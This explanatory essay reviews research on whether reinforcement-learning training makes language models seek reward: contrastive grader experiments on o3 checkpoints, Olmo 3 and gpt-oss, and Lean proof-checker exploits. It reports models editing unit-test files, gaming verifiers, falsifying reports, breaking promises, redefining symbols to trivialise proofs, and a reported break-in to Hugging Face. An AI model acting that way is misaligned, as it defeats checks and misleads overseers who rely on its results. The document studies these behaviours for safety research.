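Researchers could take a language model that already understands graders and train it by reinforcement learning only on chess, with a reward for the result and no access to the scoring code. Unlike AlphaZero, this model would have the concept of a grader, but it would still play a single game, with a reward that matches the aim of the game and no way to tamper with the score. If the model became no more inclined to seek reward, then lacking the concept could not be the only thing that protected the game systems from reward-seeking. Adding more games, and then tasks with vague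 instructions, would show whether the protection depended on having one environment or on having nothing to gain from thinking about the grader.

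## Language models trained on checkable rewards

The most practical form of the argument is that intense training won't turn a language model into a reward-seeker if its reward matches the task and it can't alter its grader. A popular training method, *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), seems able to meet those conditions. In RLVR, a program scores each answer, for instance by running tests on code or comparing a final number with a known solution. The score is often just a pass or a fail, much like the result of a game.

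But a language model begins RLVR with knowledge of graders that AlphaZero lacked, and it trains in many environments instead of one. Automatic scoring is also often less exact than it looks. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) studied tasks in which a model has to work out a rule from examples. Suppose the rule is that birds with hooked beaks eat meat. If the scoring program checks only the answers for ten particular birds, the model can pass by listing those ten answers without finding the rule. Models trained with RLVR systematically took this kind of shortcut.

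### Changing a model's beliefs about its grader

The simplest way to look for reward-seeking is to mention a grader in the prompt. Højmark and colleagues asked a late version of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, but the prompt also contained a stray block of metadata describing a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned about the grader and answered 4.

Such results are hard to interpret because a capable model may recognize the setup as a test. In a similar experiment, GPT-5.5 decided that the contrast between grader and user was a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. It might have been helping the user or trying to satisfy whoever it thought was really grading the test.

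The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through further training. For each belief, a language model wrote roughly 4,600 documents that treated it as fact, such as news articles, research papers and company memos. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models respond, so the models couldn't imitate behavior described in them.

Teaching a model one belief isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes single quotation marks may assume that users like them too, and use them to please users. In early trials, Højmark and colleagues used a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership. The model read that European law required a certain coding style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

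To prevent this, each model learns about two parties with opposite preferences. One copy learns that the grader G prefers a feature f and that another party D prefers its opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. Both then do the same tasks, and the measure is

grader gap = rate of f (G prefers f, D prefers not-f) − rate of f (G prefers not-f, D prefers f).

Suppose f is a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python, and its opposite is a longer for-loop. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of zero, and one that sides with D has a negative gap.

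When averaging over features, the researchers use log-odds instead of percentages. A feature that already appears 98% of the time can rise by at most 2 percentage points, however strong a model's tendency to please its grader. In log-odds, a rise from 50% to 73% is about as large as a rise from 90% to 96%.

### How o3 changed during training

Højmark and colleagues tested four saved versions (checkpoints) of o3 from a part of its reinforcement learning meant to improve its capabilities. None had received safety training, so they differ from the o3 that OpenAI released.

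The first experiments used three choices of coding style: comprehensions or loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping immediately. No option is better in general, so the models had little independent reason to prefer one. The parties were an OpenAI grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a model writing code. These four parties form six pairs, and testing each pair in both directions on all three features required 36 separately trained copies of each checkpoint, or 144 across the four checkpoints.

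The gap in the grader's favor over each of the three other parties, averaged across 14 coding evaluations, grew from the early to the late checkpoints. When the documents described a conflict between two of the other parties, such as users and the leadership, the gap changed comparatively little. If training had only made o3 better at absorbing documents, or more obedient to any authority they described, those gaps should have grown too. The researchers also checked whether longer reasoning could explain the result and concluded that it could not.

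The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task that involved a promise, but smaller and less certain on coding tasks with a moral dilemma and on longer programming exercises.

The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then complete a coding assignment that required it. One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 attempts.

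| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke its promise before it read any documents. So learning that the grader rewards finishing changed little, and nearly all of the gap came from the copy that learned the grader rewards honesty. Perhaps training on coding problems had already taught the late checkpoint to assume that graders reward finished tasks. After reading either set of documents, the early checkpoint broke its promise less often than before, possibly because both sets mention honesty a lot.

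In a second task, the model faces penalties unless it falsifies regulatory reports. The gap was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

However, the early checkpoint already showed some reward-seeking. On separate tests designed to bring out this behavior, the early and late checkpoints mentioned graders in their written reasoning in 30–32% of transcripts. They took final actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, whether or not they had written about it. Neither measure differs much between the two checkpoints. The contrastive test shows a change in how much behavior depends on beliefs about the grader, but some of that dependence existed before the period studied.

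### Testing the test

A measurement like this needs models whose motives researchers already know. Højmark and colleagues made three from gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, by training one to please users, one to please graders and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the test identified the right party every time. The grader-pleasing model favored graders over users by 81 percentage points. On three other evaluations, the user-pleasing model leaned slightly toward the grader. The researchers attribute this partly to gpt-oss-120b, which already favored the grader before they modified it.

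They then tested versions of two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that another team, Redwood Research, had trained on coding problems. The problems were scored by unit tests, which are short programs that check whether code works, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the test files. In the comprehension test, the mean gap in the grader's favor rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Redwood's researchers had separately got the impression that gpt-oss-120b became reward-seeking faster than Kimi.

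The documents never mention editing test files, so the larger gaps are hard to explain as a narrow trick. Redwood's training met neither condition of the argument about games, because the reward did not match the task and the models could alter their grader. The result fits the view that such failures encourage reward-seeking, but it can't show what happens without them.

### Reasoning about graders

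A model's written reasoning is another source of evidence about the same o3 run. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of a task's story. For example, a model playing a bookkeeper is metagaming if it reasons about whether hidden tests will compare its answers. It may still do what the user wants, so metagaming alone doesn't make it a reward-seeker.

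Over the run, metagaming increased on tests of alignment and capabilities, and in games such as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. On the alignment tests, the share of answers stating that the model might be in an alignment evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run contained no alignment environments. In the report-falsification task, metagaming became steadily more common while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so more verbose reasoning doesn't account for the trend. The model also searched more often for files that might contain a grader.

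Misbehavior did not consistently increase as the model reasoned more about graders. In one survey task, the model's reasoning covered a growing range of ideas about what might earn reward, but its rate of misaligned actions was about the same at the end as at the start. OpenAI also reports that successful reward hacking stayed very rare across the training environments during this part of the run.

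That last finding makes it less likely that o3 learned to think about graders mainly by being rewarded for cheating. Thinking about a grader can also help with honest work, as in the earlier example of the vague request. But a low rate of detected hacking doesn't establish that the rewards matched the tasks, because a grader that gives slightly higher scores to answers presented a certain way would rarely produce anything that looks like a hack.

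Experiments at Anthropic suggest that this kind of bias plays a part in some models. According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic found internal representations of graders in its model Claude Fable 5, and the model earned less reward in training environments when researchers weakened them. In terms of the simple selection equation, this is direct evidence that thinking about the grader can have a positive reward advantage. A commenter on their post quotes a passage from Anthropic's report that describes the effects as mainly superficial. The model lost some habits of style and presentation that graders encourage but that are "not even obviously desirable." So part of the advantage probably came from a mismatch between the graders and what the designers wanted. Anthropic had also picked these environments for their high risk of exploitation.

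Later training did not reliably remove metagaming from o3. Between the end of the capabilities run and release, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% on an impossible coding task. On the report-falsification task, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7% and falsification almost disappeared, but OpenAI could not tell whether the model's reasons had changed or it had merely stopped writing them down. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of internal conversations with its coding agent and about 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies.

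How worrying this is depends partly on why a model seeks a grader's approval. According to a comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, many people who first read o3's late reasoning took the model for "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker" and were less concerned as a result. A model that seeks a high score only on the present task has no obvious reason to plan beyond it. Meinke (2026), who supervised the contrastive experiments, is more concerned. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke considers today's models "pretty convergently" reward-seeking and blames this for an incident in which models broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Meinke argues that training had surely never rewarded that particular break-in, so the models must have worked out for themselves that it would raise their score.

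### A null result in Olmo 3

If models converge on reward-seeking, the o3 result should appear in other models. On 4 December 2026, vigji reported an attempt to repeat it on Olmo 3, made during ARENA 9.0, a training course in AI safety research. Olmo 3 suits this test because its maker, the research institute Ai2, released checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Ai2's paper *Olmo 3* also promises "full traceability" back to the training data, whereas outsiders know little about o3's training data.

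vigji followed the original design, using synthetic documents to teach checkpoints what their grader liked and what another party liked. vigji found no shift toward the grader after RLVR. The code, the documents and every output are published, so the result is unusually easy to check.

The test can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's motives. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times before they got reliable results, and they warn that a null result on a new model may only mean the setup was poor. Their own models sometimes stated an implanted fact when asked but failed to use it while coding.

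Another possibility is that the effect was too small to detect. OpenAI hasn't published how much compute o3's run used, but Olmo 3's run was almost certainly smaller. o3's gap on the promise task grew by about 3.5 in log-odds between the early and late checkpoints. If this growth is proportional to the amount of training, the gap of a model trained a hundredth as much would grow by 0.035. With 300 attempts per condition and rates near 50%, the margin of error from random variation alone is about ±0.45, so the test would almost certainly miss the change.

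Olmo 3's reasoning did change with reinforcement learning. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of Olmo 3* measured on five safety benchmarks how often the model's output included a statement that it might be in an evaluation. The rate was about 1% during the initial training on text. It rose with training on example answers, fell sharply with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and rose again with RLVR. The rate at the start of RLVR therefore depends heavily on the kind of training just before it.

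The same post cites a comparison by the interpretability company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute of two versions of Olmo with the same initial training and the same data at every later stage. The only difference was that the second version had about three more weeks of RLVR, and its outputs mentioned being evaluated roughly twice as often. This is much closer to a test of optimization intensity than any comparison between o3 and Olmo 3, although it measures awareness of evaluation, not reward-seeking. A natural next step would be to run the contrastive test on these two versions.

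### Why neither result is a clean test

A test of the claim about language models would need a reward that matches the task, a grader that the model can't alter, and a way to vary the intensity of training while holding everything else constant. The experiments so far fail to meet these conditions in different ways.

| Comparison | Reward matched the task? | Model could alter the grader? | What changed besides the amount of training | Change in the grader gap |
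|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, early and late | Unknown | Unknown | Skill, knowledge of graders, range of tasks practiced | Rose |
| Olmo 3, before and after RLVR | Not shown to be exact | Not shown to be impossible | Much the same, in a smaller run | No rise found |
| gpt-oss-120b, before and after Redwood's training | No | Yes, by editing test files | Practice at cheating | Rose from 33 to 86 points |

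The o3 result would refute the claim about language models if o3's rewards had been exact and it had been unable to tamper with its graders, but nobody has shown that either condition held. The late checkpoint had also seen more tasks than the early one and was a better programmer, so even within a single run, training intensity increased along with other factors that could promote reward-seeking.

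Olmo 3 trained on checkable rewards without becoming reward-seeking, but this may not support the argument. Its run may have been too short to produce reward-seeking even with badly flawed rewards. Olmo 3 and o3 also come from different model families. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* found that gpt-oss models trained on some of the 26 kinds of exploit in a testbed became more likely to use others they had not practiced, whether or not the prompt asked them to cheat. Families differ in how readily such habits spread, so a difference between o3 and Olmo 3 could come from their earlier training rather than their rewards.

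### Rewards from a proof checker

In formal mathematics, language models can be trained on a reward much closer to the one in chess. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Given a theorem and a proposed proof, Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds.

DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to write proofs in Lean by reinforcement learning. Lean defines the legal steps and what counts as success, as the rules code does in chess. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof as inspired by AlphaZero. In July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and a geometry program had together solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the level of a silver medalist.

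Unlike in chess, each episode needs a new theorem, and its formal statement may not mean what a mathematician intended. For example, an exercise might say "let x be a number between 0 and 1; prove that x² is less than x." If the person or program that translates it into Lean declares x to be a whole number, no such x exists, so every claim about x is true by default. A prover can then earn full reward by showing that the assumptions contradict each other, without doing the exercise. The proof is valid, but the reward no longer matches the task.

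The documented exploits involve the software around the theorem. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning with Lean as its checker. The scoring code checked that the proof compiled and that the text of the target theorem was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around the theorem, including by adding its own definitions and commands. A new definition can change what a symbol such as "<" refers to, which can make a theorem trivial to prove without changing its wording. The designers found severe reward hacking, which had also inflated their evaluation scores.

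They then wrote a program that breaks each submission into its grammatical parts and looks for forbidden ones. They resumed training from step 80 with this check in place, which largely suppressed the cheating. Even an exact checker guarantees little if the model can choose part of the checker's input.

Lean itself has also had bugs. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) cites a report by Ren and colleagues that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a small Chinese model, exploited a flaw in version 4.9.0 involving "apply?", a command that searches Lean's library for a useful next step. The paper's own method is closely related to AlphaZero, since it combines tree search with Lean's verdict as the reward. The paper argues for auditing proofs at the level of the *kernel*, the small core of Lean that checks the finished chain of inferences. The surrounding program is much larger, and a mistake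 there can make an incomplete proof look finished. The kernel is therefore a better analogue of the short rules code in chess than Lean as a whole.

None of this shows that the provers were reward-seekers. A prover can find a rewarded command by chance and use it more and more, much as the CoastRunners boat learned its exploit. It could also exploit the same bug deliberately, because it understands that Lean is scoring it. There seems to be no published test that distinguishes between these explanations in AlphaProof or any other system trained mainly on whether Lean accepts its proofs.

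Such a test would need some care, since every good Lean user thinks about what Lean will accept. A prover that avoids a command because it runs too slowly is modeling its grader to do its job. The contrastive method avoids this problem by using choices that don't affect whether a proof is valid. One copy of a prover could learn that the training process gives extra credit for many short lemmas while mathematicians prefer one continuous proof, and another copy could learn the opposite. A prover that aimed only to write valid proofs, or to serve the people reading them, would have no reason to choose whichever style earns extra credit.

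The two branches of LongCat-Flash-Prover's training would be good subjects for the contrastive test. The model's designers compared step 100 of the run with the faulty reward to step 96 of the repaired run. These two versions have almost the same history and amount of training, but differ in whether the reward recently matched the task. If the test found a larger grader gap only in the version from the faulty run, the faulty reward would be the likely cause. A similar gap in both would be harder to interpret, because even the repaired version spent its first 80 steps with the faulty reward. To find out what an exact reward does on its own, the designers would have to restart from step 0 with the repaired checker and train for much longer.
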